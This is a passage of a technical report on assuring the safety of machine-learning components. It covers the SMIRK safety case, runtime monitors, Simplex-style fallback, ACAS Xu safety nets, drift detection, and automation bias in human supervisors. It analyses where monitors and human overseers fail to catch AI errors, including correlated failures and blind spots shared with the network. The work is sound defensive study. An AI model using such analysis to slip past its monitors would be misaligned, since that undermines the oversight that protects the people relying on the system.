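In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete safety case for a learned component, along with its code and data. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. The team followed AMLAS, a University of York method for the machine-learning part of a safety case. AMLAS starts with the component's role in the system and its safety requirements, then calls for evidence on the data, training, verification and deployment. Following AMLAS produced 34 separate items, even for this small demonstrator.

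SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and a second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that do not resemble the training data. If the object passes both checks and satisfies a few simple rules, the car brakes. The operating domain is a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 kilometres an hour, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

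The team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something else, and set numerical limits for both. Engineers who had not helped develop the network then tested it on images the developers had not used.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
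| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections. The anomaly detector corrected this, but it also rejected real pedestrians, so the component missed far more of them. Borg and colleagues concluded that the complete component met all its requirements. But for the last requirement they used a limit of 3 per cent, whereas the written requirement allows only 1 per cent, and the component did not meet that limit.

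Of the 2,762 extra misses that the anomaly detector caused, 2,546 were images of a single figure, a construction worker. The detector had trained on three figures in casual or business clothes, so the worker's clothing may be the reason. Once SMIRK has rejected an object as an anomaly, it treats it as one from then on. A single wrong rejection could therefore stop it from braking for that person at all, and a miss rate per image does not reflect this.

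The verification set had 208,884 images but only three human figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and the construction worker. The images covered many distances, speeds and angles, but the results are weak evidence of how the network would handle a fourth person.

The team also tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second, and the car hardly slowed before hitting them. The system met its requirement to brake but did not have enough room to stop. If the 25 encounters had been a random sample of real ones, they would have supported a claim that SMIRK fails to brake in at most about 1 in 9 encounters. The team instead chose them to cover every pair of test conditions,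 which is a good way to find faults but does not reflect how often each condition occurs.

Borg and colleagues acknowledged other gaps. The component detected only 78 per cent of figures at the edge of the image, and it did poorly on distant children. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that they switched it off within ten metres. The simulated scenes contained only what somebody had put there, so they included few of the objects that might confuse the network on a real road. The accuracy limit of 93 per cent came from an example in the AMLAS guidance, with some checks in the simulator. Unlike Pai's limit, it was not based on a tolerable rate of accidents.

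More recent work applies similar methods to other kinds of component. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error. Its example is a vehicle that must reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) attaches confidence values to the claims in a safety case for automated valet parking and links them to evidence from operation. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) covers driving models that combine vision, language and action. Moving from a simulator to a real machine is still difficult, and the comparison of case studies in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists it as an open problem for a robot designed to grasp space debris.

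### Benchmarks and parallel running

The sandbox participants suggested ways to gather evidence beyond a single pre-deployment test. One was to compare the system with a fixed benchmark. This can be a set of inputs with known answers, including some from the edges of the operating domain, that engineers run through the system at intervals. If the weld network's score falls while its weights stay the same, the camera or the lamp may have aged. The benchmark can also be a simpler model that does the same job, so that engineers can see whether the AI adds anything. The participants also thought that some tests usually done at the factory might have to be done on site, because light and temperature can change how the AI performs.

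In parallel running, the AI works alongside the existing method but nobody acts on its output. It faces the real mix of inputs, and people can study every disagreement. Suppose inspectors and the weld network examine the same welds separately. The inspectors find 90 cracks, the network finds 88, and 80 of these are the same cracks. Together they have found 98. If their misses are independent, the total number of cracks is about

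90 × 88 / 80 = 99

so both have missed about one. But fine cracks are hard for people and networks alike. If the welds also had ten cracks too fine for either to see, none of the figures would change. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weak evidence that a weld is sound, and the operator needs a different technique, such as ultrasound, to check a sample of the welds that both have cleared.

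Parallel running is also slow when defects are rare. If a plant develops ten new cracks a year, it would take about three years to collect the 29 needed to support even a claimed miss rate of 1 in 10.

### From adviser to autonomous action

ONR and the Environment Agency recommend introducing AI in phases. For structural inspection, the AI would first advise a panel of experts. It would then make decisions that people could review, and might eventually do so without review, using continuous monitoring data. It would begin on equipment with no safety significance. ONR thought it would be difficult to use machine learning as the main argument for the structures that matter most to safety.

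Each phase needs its own requirements, because the same component can improve safety in one role and reduce it in another. Suppose the inspectors and the network each detect 90 per cent of cracks, and their misses are independent. If the network acts as an adviser, inspectors examine every weld as before and follow up anything it reports. A crack escapes only if both miss it, so together they detect 99 per cent. If the network acts as a supervisor, inspectors examine only the welds it flags. A crack is then found only if both detect it, so detection falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. To keep detection at 90 per cent in this role, the network would have to flag every cracked weld. The operator might accept a lower rate to reduce inspectors' radiation dose, but would have to justify it.

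The 99 per cent figure also depends on inspectors searching as carefully as before, which they may not do once they trust the network.

Moving to the supervisory role also removes a source of evidence. While inspectors examine every weld, they can find cracks that the network missed, but they lose this ability once they stop examining the welds it clears. The operator can keep some of this evidence by inspecting a random sample of cleared welds. It is also sensible to decide in advance what results would justify moving to the next phase or returning to the previous one.

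### Moving a component to a new use

Under the rule, training data is presumed inadequate after a move to a new operation or phase unless the operator shows otherwise. This is reasonable because the old data still shapes the component's answers, and a component in unfamiliar conditions may give no sign that anything is wrong.

Separate limits for each crack size help when only the mix of sizes changes. Take a component that exactly meets the invented limits above. In a plant where 20 per cent of cracks are long, 60 per cent medium and 20 per cent short, it misses about 10 per cent overall. In a plant where 20 per cent are medium and 80 per cent short, it misses 18 per cent. The operator can calculate this without another test. But if the second plant uses a different steel or has rougher welds, the miss rate for each size may change, and only tests on welds from that plant can show by how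 much.

The right answers can change too. The sandbox participants noted that an organisation's attitude to defects may shift, so that engineers come to tolerate a crack they would once have repaired. A network trained on the old decisions will still apply the old standard.

A change of phase can have similar effects even at the same plant. As an adviser, the weld network might receive only the images that inspectors chose to take, while as a supervisor it would receive images of every weld. Inspectors would then examine only the welds it flagged, so they would confirm only cracks it had already found. Retraining it on those cracks would not help it find the ones it misses.

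### What the proposal adds

Checking sampled outputs is still testing, so the statistics of rare failures still apply. ONR and the Environment Agency ask whether the whole system meets its requirements "to the defined reliability", which again requires a reliability figure. If a robot works faultlessly for a year, that is almost no evidence that it will breach its containment less than once in 10,000 years.

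Requirements on the whole system make the reliability target easier to reach, because other equipment and people can tolerate some of the component's errors. In Pai's example, the network could miss 1 image in 10. Tests of the whole system also include the camera, the lighting and the staff, any of which could spoil the result of a good network. And because a written requirement defines failure, the operator can keep counting failures in service and withdraw the component if there are too many.

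Good output can still hide problems. If a conventional limiter blocks every bad movement, the robot's finished work may look perfect while its network gets steadily worse. The operator should therefore count how often the limiter acts as well as how often the work goes wrong. The operator should also monitor side effects, since a robot could meet its target for processed material while producing far more waste than expected. The sandbox participants suggested a separate system for this.

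Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and that a lack of crashes during tests would not be enough. An operator who relies on output requirements because the network's development offers little evidence still has to provide good evidence about the design of everything around the network.

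In some jobs, people can check every output before it matters, which avoids the sampling problem. If the glovebox robot seals radioactive material into cans, the operator can leak-test each can before it leaves. The safety case then depends on the leak test, and a bad seal by the robot causes only delay and extra work. This helps much less with the weld network. An inspector can easily recheck each crack the network reports, but checking every weld it clears would mean repeating the whole inspection.

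## What can automatic monitors catch, and what do they miss?

A monitor is a program that looks for signs of trouble each time a neural network gives an answer. When it finds a problem, it triggers a recovery action, such as stopping the machine. If a network inspects welds, a monitor could check every answer, whereas no plant could afford to have inspectors recheck every weld the network clears.

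Adelard distinguishes three kinds of automatic monitor. Environment monitors check whether the inputs and surroundings are within the operating domain. Health monitors check the AI component's internal state for signs of uncertainty, and behaviour monitors check whether the component's outputs stay within safe bounds.

### Inputs, internal state and outputs

An environment monitor works well when instruments can check whether conditions are within the limits of the operating domain. A light meter can show that the lamp over a weld has failed, and satellite positioning can show that a vehicle has left its permitted area. Limits on the content of an image are harder to check. A person can tell whether a photograph shows clear daylight, but a program may need its own neural network to do so.

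The written domain may also differ from the conditions in which the network works, because those conditions depend on the training data. A monitor can learn what a normal image looks like from the same data, but it then has the same weaknesses as the data. If a few dozen training images show wet welds, the monitor may accept wet welds as familiar even though the network had too few examples to learn to judge them. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such monitors at present. An operator can instead narrow the domain until instruments can check it, or change the surroundings, for example by installing brighter lamps and a light meter.

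One type of health monitor records a network's internal values for training images that the network handled correctly, and raises an alarm when a new image produces values outside the recorded range. Another makes small changes to the image and checks whether the network's output changes. These methods can reveal problems that checking the image alone would miss. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) explains that an image can look valid and lead to a confident output even when the internal features the network normally relies on are absent, and proposes discarding the output in that case. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists the network's input, output and internal representation of the situation as things to monitor.

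A health monitor can miss errors because its evidence comes from the network it is checking. If the network has learned to treat a certain kind of shadow as a crack, the shadow may produce the same internal values as a real crack, and the monitor will detect nothing unusual.

A behaviour monitor can often be a conventional program. It can check a robot's speed and position, or whether a runway detected in one image vanishes from the next. It cannot detect a wrong output that looks plausible. The weld network can answer only "crack" or "no crack", and both are always plausible, so a monitor that checks only the answer cannot catch errors. According to Adelard, when a robot plans a long sequence of actions, nobody can generally tell beforehand whether the plan is correct, so a monitor can react only once the robot is in an unsafe state.

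### Why a confidence score is not a probability

Many networks give a percentage with each answer, and using it as a health monitor is tempting. The percentage usually comes from a formula. The last layer of the weld network produces a raw score for each answer, say a for "crack" and b for "no crack", and the program converts them as follows:

confidence in "crack" = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If the raw scores a and b are 4 and 1, the confidence is 95 per cent. Another network whose raw scores are twice as large for every image would give the same answers and make the same mistakes, but its confidence for this image would be 99.8 per cent. The percentage therefore depends on the scale of the raw scores as well as the evidence in the image. Training tends to increase the scale, because it favours confident correct answers on the training images.

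The formula also divides 100 per cent among the available answers, even if none of them fits. A photograph of a coffee cup would still get a confidence for "crack" and one for "no crack", and either could be 99 per cent.

Developers can check the network's confidence scores against its results. If it is right on only 900 of 1,000 images that it scored at about 95 per cent, they can rescale the scores to match. But the corrected scores are valid only for a mix of images similar to the one tested, and a monitor has to work when the mix changes. Adelard advises against using such scores in reliability calculations. The scores can still help rank images so that an inspector looks at the least certain ones first.

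### Failures that coincide

A monitor's value depends on how often it misses the AI's actual failures:

P(undetected failure) = P(AI fails) × P(monitor misses the failure, given that the AI fails)

Suppose the AI fails on 1 per cent of demands. If the monitor misses 1 per cent of those failures, 1 demand in 10,000 ends in an undetected failure. If it misses 30 per cent, 30 in 10,000 do. A monitor could miss only 1 per cent of faults in a general test and still miss 30 per cent of the AI's errors, because the AI tends to fail on difficult inputs, which may be difficult for the monitor too.

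A monitor's miss rate is the share of AI failures it doesn't catch, so testers have to measure it on inputs that the AI gets wrong. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is no higher than 1 in 100, they need a test in which the monitor catches all of 299 AI failures. An AI that fails on 1 per cent of demands has to process about 30,000 demands to produce that many failures.

Using a second network as the monitor runs into the same difficulty. Suppose that 2 per cent of images are hard, and that two separately developed networks each fail on 40 per cent of the hard images and on 1 in 500 of the others. Each fails on about 1 per cent of images overall. Even if their failures are independent within each group, both fail on about

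0.02 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0032

of all images. That is 32 times the 1 in 10,000 that anyone would get by multiplying 1 per cent by 1 per cent.

Voting can help even less. When three such networks take a majority vote on a yes-or-no question, at least two are wrong on 35 per cent of the hard images. The vote is therefore wrong on about 0.7 per cent of all images, compared with 1 per cent for a single network. If their failures were fully independent, the vote would be wrong on 0.03 per cent.

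*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) still recommends diverse components, because even partly independent ones can improve safety. It advises engineers not to assume that failures are independent and, where possible, to measure how far they coincide. ONR's route map suggests combining different kinds of components, with a deep neural network for performance and a decision tree or set of rules that can veto its decisions. People can read a small tree, so they have a better chance of finding its mistakes before it goes into service.

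### A monitor that may be perfect

Multiplying probabilities is legitimate in one important case. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked it out in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, with the Sizewell B reactor in mind. Sizewell B has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it is free of faults, and its required probability of failure on demand (pfd) was 1 in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that an assessor might reasonably believe its design has no dangerous faults. If it has none, a design fault would never make it fail, however long it was in service.

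Let p_A be the chance that the complex system fails on a random demand, and let p_B be the chance that the simple system is not perfect in this sense. Both can fail together only if the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect, so

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

A difficult demand makes the complex system more likely to fail, but it cannot introduce a flaw into a perfect design. The probability that the complex system fails can therefore be multiplied by the probability that the monitor's design is flawed, even though two ordinary failure rates cannot be multiplied. If the silo's network digs too deep on 1 demand in 100, and the depth limiter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous design flaw, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware breakdowns, which an operator would have to add.

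An assessor does not know p_A and p_B exactly, and doubts about them may be linked. For instance, the engineers might have misunderstood how hydrogen collects in the silo, which would undermine both the network's training and the limiter's setting. Littlewood and Rushby show that three estimates can still give a cautious bound under plausible assumptions. But if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a shared misunderstanding defeats both systems, improving either one cannot bring the probability that both fail below 1 in 10,000.

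To support a claim of perfection, they suggest a formal specification that captures the hazard, a proof that the software meets it, and tests without failures. A neural network that monitors camera images has no such specification. Its p_B is close to 1, so the bound is no better than p_A, and this argument doesn't show that the monitor adds any reliability. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the reasoning to a "quasi-perfect" channel, one that might fail, but extremely rarely. This condition is slightly weaker, but nobody could yet show that an image network meets it either.

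Even a perfectly designed system can act on bad data. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia. Airbus uses diverse software in its flight controls, but the software that filtered spikes out of one set of sensor readings had no diverse backup, and its algorithm was poor. A monitor that takes its readings from the AI's own camera has the same weakness, because bad data from the camera can mislead both the AI and the monitor.

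### Switching to a simpler controller

In runtime assurance, a simple checker supervises a complex controller. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has a complex controller, a checker, a switch and a trusted fallback controller.

Imagine an AI-driven trolley that carries drums of waste through a store. The fallback simply applies the brakes. Ten times a second, the system goes through these steps:

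1. A laser rangefinder, separate from the AI's camera, measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a wheel sensor measures the speed.
2. The AI proposes a command.
3. The checker works out where the trolley could be at the next step if it accelerated as hard as its motor allows.
4. The checker calculates whether the brakes could still stop the trolley in time from there.
5. If they could, the switch passes on the AI's command. If not, the fallback takes over.
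6. The AI regains control only once there is a comfortable margin, so that control does not flicker back and forth.

Suppose the trolley is moving at 2 metres a second and can speed up or brake at 1 metre per second squared. In a tenth of a second it could travel 0.2 metres and reach 2.1 metres a second. Braking from that speed takes 2.1² / 2, or about 2.2 metres. The fallback must therefore take over when the nearest obstacle is 2.4 metres away.

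The safety argument doesn't depend on how good the AI is, because the trolley starts in a state from which it can stop, and the checker allows only commands that lead to another such state. The argument does depend on the brakes, the rangefinder and whether the rule covers every case. For example, the laser might pass through a glass door, or somebody might step out from behind a drum one metre ahead.

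Cautious assumptions make the AI less useful. If a wet floor could halve the trolley's braking, it would need 4.6 metres to stop instead of 2.4. In a store with only four metres between rows of drums, it could never drive towards a row at full speed. The operator could limit the trolley to 1 metre a second, at which it needs only 1.3 metres to stop even on a wet floor, or keep the floor dry and install a sensor to confirm that it is. Knowing more about the plant lets the operator give the AI more freedom without new evidence about the AI itself.

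Adelard describes this trade-off using a safe region, where the system causes no harm, and an effective region, where the AI does its job well. Normal operation should stay inside both. For a trolley, the boundary of the safe region is a distance that depends on speed. The boundary is far more complicated for a component with many inputs, and the effective region may have holes where the AI fails unexpectedly.

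### A collision-avoidance system with a safety net

The neural version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, shows how good a monitor can be when developers know the right answer for every input. The horizontal part of the system takes as input the distance between two aircraft, their directions and speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and its previous advisory. It outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The designers calculated the best advisory for a grid of encounters and stored the results in five tables.

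Each ACAS-Xu lookup table covers nearly 90 million encounters and takes up 944 megabytes (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*). The five tables together need 4.7 gigabytes, but a recent flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the tables in about half a megabyte each.

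Boniol and colleagues compared five of these networks with the tables. The networks gave the correct advisory in 92 to 99 per cent of cases where it was "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of cases where the aircraft needed to turn. An overall score can hide this weakness. If 95 per cent of encounters needed no turn, a network that was right on 97 per cent of those and 63 per cent of the rest would score 95 per cent.

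Some of these errors may be harmless, such as a strong turn in place of a weak one. Analysts have to follow whole encounters to find out whether errors lead to collisions, because each advisory changes the aircraft's path and so affects the next advisory. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) did this for an early version and found that its neural network compression was unsafe.

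One remedy, which *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* explored, is to combine the networks with part of the original tables. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built such a combination for a reduced, open-source version of the system. They ran the trained networks on every point of the grid and stored each input that produced a wrong advisory, along with the correct advisory. In flight, a check module would look for the current input among the stored errors. It would return the stored advisory if it found the input, and the network's advisory otherwise.

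The horizontal networks were right on 99.65 per cent of the grid points and the vertical networks on 97.77 per cent, which left roughly 7,500 and 800,000 errors to store, respectively. Combining a network with its stored errors gives exactly the table's advisory at every grid point, however poor the network is, though a worse network needs a longer list of errors.

This is a much stronger result than any test on a sample could give, but it has limits. Real encounters fall between grid points, and the system rounds them to the nearest one, so the guarantee does not cover what happens in between. The guarantee also holds only if the flight computer reproduces the networks' answers exactly. And the tables may be wrong. Boniol and colleagues found that the tables lack several properties that researchers had expected of the system and had proved for some of its networks.

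The case for using AI here to save memory is also weaker than it looks. The combined systems take up about 5 megabytes for the horizontal part and 234 for the vertical. Christensen and colleagues compare this with at least 4 gigabytes for a version based only on tables, but that figure comes from a system with far more grid points. Listing the reduced version's advisories at one byte each would take only about 2 megabytes for the horizontal part and 36 for the vertical. Christensen and colleagues expect more compact storage would shrink the vertical system to about 20 megabytes.

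Boniol and colleagues compressed the full horizontal tables without AI. They turned each table into a diagram of yes-or-no questions and merged repeated branches. Each diagram takes up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes and reproduces every advisory in its table exactly. The diagrams do not store how good the other advisories would have been, so they cannot yet handle several approaching aircraft at once.

An operator of the weld network could not use either method, because nobody has a table with the right answer for every possible photograph of a weld.

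### Detecting unfamiliar images

Without such a table, developers often build monitors that reject inputs unlike the training data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued that this is the wrong goal. A network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one, so a monitor that detects unfamiliar images well can give a false impression of safety. They proposed judging monitors by how many wrong answers they reject.

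In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) applied this test to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an answer as correct only if the network's outline closely matched the real runway and it reported no other runways. By this strict standard, the network failed on 20.2 per cent of the test images.

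They then added three monitors. The first used the aircraft's recorded position and attitude to check whether it was on a normal approach. The second compared four properties of the image, including brightness and the number of edges, with those of the training images. The third looked for unusual values near the end of the network. The table gives the results for each monitor and for all three together, with percentages calculated from the published figures.

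| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected about half of the wrong answers but also 39 per cent of the correct ones, so the answers they accepted were hardly more reliable than before. The image-properties monitor did little better than rejecting images at random. The internal-values monitor alone achieved most of the improvement while rejecting about a quarter as many answers. Dario and colleagues concluded that the system would reject too many usable images for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the method, so better ones may be possible.

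The results were very different when they corrupted the images with blur, fog, glare or electronic noise. With the heaviest noise, the network failed on 82 per cent of the images. The image-properties monitor rejected all of them, while the internal-values monitor caught only 6 per cent of the errors, probably because the noise disrupted the network's internal values as well. With light noise, the network was still right on 68 per cent of the images, but the image-properties monitor rejected nearly all of those too. It also missed most of the errors that moderate frosting caused, so a monitor's detection rate for one kind of corruption is a poor guide to its rate for another.

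This makes it hard to state a detection rate in a safety case. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) points out that nobody has a representative sample of the unfamiliar inputs a component might meet. Developers can measure false alarms and compare monitors, but they cannot measure the share of all unfamiliar inputs that a monitor will catch. They can do better with specific, measurable conditions. In one example, half of all uses outside the intended scope occur because a car has left Germany, and a location check detects 99 per cent of these. The check then catches at least 49.5 per cent of all out-of-scope uses, if the estimate of one half is right.

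### How false alarms add up

Even a low false-alarm rate can stop a machine often. Suppose the glovebox robot makes 10,000 movements a year and its AI makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 1,000, or 10 a year. A monitor that misses 30 per cent of these errors catches seven. If it also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the good movements, it adds about 100 needless stops, so only 7 of about 107 alarms are real. If staff spend a working day investigating each alarm, the robot is out of use for almost half the working year, and staff may stop taking the alarms seriously.

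Cameras make this worse because they produce so many images. At ten images a second, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 raises a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. The designer can require several alarms in a row before the machine stops, but this delays the response to real failures, and the trolley travels another 20 centimetres for each extra image. A long run of similar images can also set off many false alarms together.

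The designer can also make the monitor less sensitive, which reduces false alarms but lets more failures through. The right balance depends on the consequences of a needless stop. Stopping a glovebox robot wastes time. In an aircraft, false alerts add to the pilots' workload, and Christensen and colleagues note that the collision-avoidance system now in use often produces them. Littlewood and Rushby point out a similar drawback of extra protection channels: a second channel that can shut down a reactor may also shut it down needlessly.

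### Drift

A monitor that checks one input at a time can miss drift, because each image may look normal while the mix changes. Suppose that 1 in 100 training images for the silo's network was darker than a certain level. The operator would then expect about five images that dark among the last 500. If there are 15, none of them needs to be unusual enough to set off an alarm, but the chance of seeing that many without a change in conditions is only about 1 in 5,000.

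A check on the input data detects what CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC call data drift, in which the original data no longer represents the data in operation. They distinguish this from model drift, in which the model no longer matches what it is meant to represent. For example, a change in the steel may make a certain surface mark on a weld more likely to be a dangerous crack, even though the images look the same as before. No check on the images alone would reveal this, so people have to compare some of the network's answers with the truth.

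This comparison takes time. Suppose the operator checks 1,000 answers and investigates if 16 or more are wrong. If the error rate is still 1 per cent, the check will prompt a needless investigation less than 5 per cent of the time. If the rate has doubled to 2 per cent, the check will detect the increase about 84 per cent of the time. A plant that inspects 20 welds a week would need nearly a year to collect 1,000 answers, even if it checked every one.

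Developers can make a network less sensitive to drift by training it on a wider range of conditions, but Adelard notes that this may make it less accurate in usual conditions. A network trained only on images from one new camera might do best on the first day and get worse as the lens gets scratched. The operator has to decide how much accuracy to give up for stability, and at what level of drift to withdraw the component.

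### Choosing the recovery action

An alarm helps only if the system can act safely in the time that remains. The monitor and the recovery equipment can each fail. If the monitor misses 1 per cent of the trolley's dangerous commands and the brakes fail 1 per cent of the times it triggers them, about 2 per cent of dangerous commands will still cause harm.

The right action also depends on how long the problem lasts. If a monitor rejects one image of a runway, the landing system can ignore it and use the next. In fog the monitor may reject every image, and the aircraft then needs another source of guidance or must abandon the landing. Designers can allow for this with several levels of response. Adelard's scheme lets a system carry on through a disturbance if it remains safe and effective, and intervenes when its safety or effectiveness is in doubt. The trolley could slow down when its camera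 image becomes unclear, and stop only if the rangefinder shows an obstacle within braking distance.

Stopping can itself be dangerous, for example when a car brakes hard on a motorway because of a false alarm. The alternative is to hand over to another system that can continue the task. The chemical plant that Winther and Fredriksen describe can do this because its old control program still works. Most AI components do jobs that no conventional program can do, and Adelard expects that a person will usually take over when their monitors raise an alarm.

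## Can a human supervisor be the safeguard?

A person who takes over from an AI component prevents harm only if they notice the failure, understand it, have time to act, and have an action that works. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a supervisor notices 90 per cent of a robot's dangerous errors, interprets 95 per cent of those correctly and reacts in time to 95 per cent of the rest, and that the stop button works 99 per cent of the time. The share of errors that the supervisor stops is

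0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.80

One error in five gets through. This safeguard would miss even the lowest safety integrity level, although none of the four figures looks bad.

People often fail to notice what they are not looking for. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83 per cent of the radiologists missed it.

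A failure is easier to understand in conventional equipment than in a neural network, which nobody can memorise. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits behind their instruments and check one instrument against another.

A supervisor may have little time to act, because they have to see both the danger and the machine's failure to deal with it. The AI-driven trolley, travelling at 2 metres a second, needs two metres to stop. If it normally starts braking four metres from an obstacle, the supervisor cannot tell that anything is wrong until the trolley passes that point, and then has one second to press the button. Making the trolley brake from eight metres would give the supervisor three seconds.

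Even a prompt response may not work. Stopping the silo's grab after it has dug a crater does not put the hydrogen back.

### The Uber test car

One night in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and a test driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019.

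The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The system sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond.

The driver had been looking at a phone for much of the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. Some months earlier, Uber had gone from two people in each test car to one, and it rarely reviewed the video available of its drivers.

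### When the AI is usually right

Human-factors researchers call it "complacency" when people check a machine less because it normally works, and "automation bias" when they accept its output without verifying it independently. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), explained both by how people allocate their attention. A supervisor with other work will tend to give less attention to a machine that rarely needs it.

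People also find rare problems harder to spot even when no automation is involved. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated baggage images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did.

Making an AI component more reliable may therefore reduce harm less than expected. Suppose a robot errs on 1 movement in 100 and its supervisor misses a tenth of the errors, so 1 movement in 1,000 ends in an uncaught error. If a better robot errs on 1 movement in 1,000 but the supervisor now misses half the errors, 1 movement in 2,000 ends in an uncaught error, so a tenfold cut in the robot's error rate only halves the rate of uncaught errors.

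This complicates the advice to assume that the AI component has failed. A supervisor would stay alert if the component failed all the time, but would find it harder to catch a single failure after the component had worked correctly for months. The safety case has to be based on that single failure.

Much of the experimental evidence on professionals comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an early experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

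AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study that Taib, Chen and colleagues published in July 2026, in which ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without the tool to 39 per cent with it. When the tool wrongly marked healthy images, the readers correctly cleared more of them than they had without AI. The study was small and the readers had little practice with the tool, but it measured how often people catch what the AI misses, which is the figure a safety case needs. An analyst who used the readers' unaided performance would have put their miss rate for these cancers at 29 per cent instead of 61.

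*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations available to half the doctors. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, while the others, whose recommendations were all correct, scored 85 per cent. The gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, so it doesn't show that the doctors would have done better with no AI.

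Other studies found weaker effects or none. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work, whereas many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the answer. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment and those who had not. This is reassuring about ordinary practice, but the trial did not test how doctors respond to a wrong assessment.

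AI can also improve the overall result while people catch fewer of its errors. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) reports better cancer detection with AI support. In the weld example, inspectors working alone find 90 per cent of cracks. If a network finds 90 per cent and the inspectors find only half of the rest, together they would find 95 per cent. The inspectors would still be a weak safeguard against the network's mistakes, because they would miss half of the cracks it missed.

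### Plausible advice in a nuclear plant

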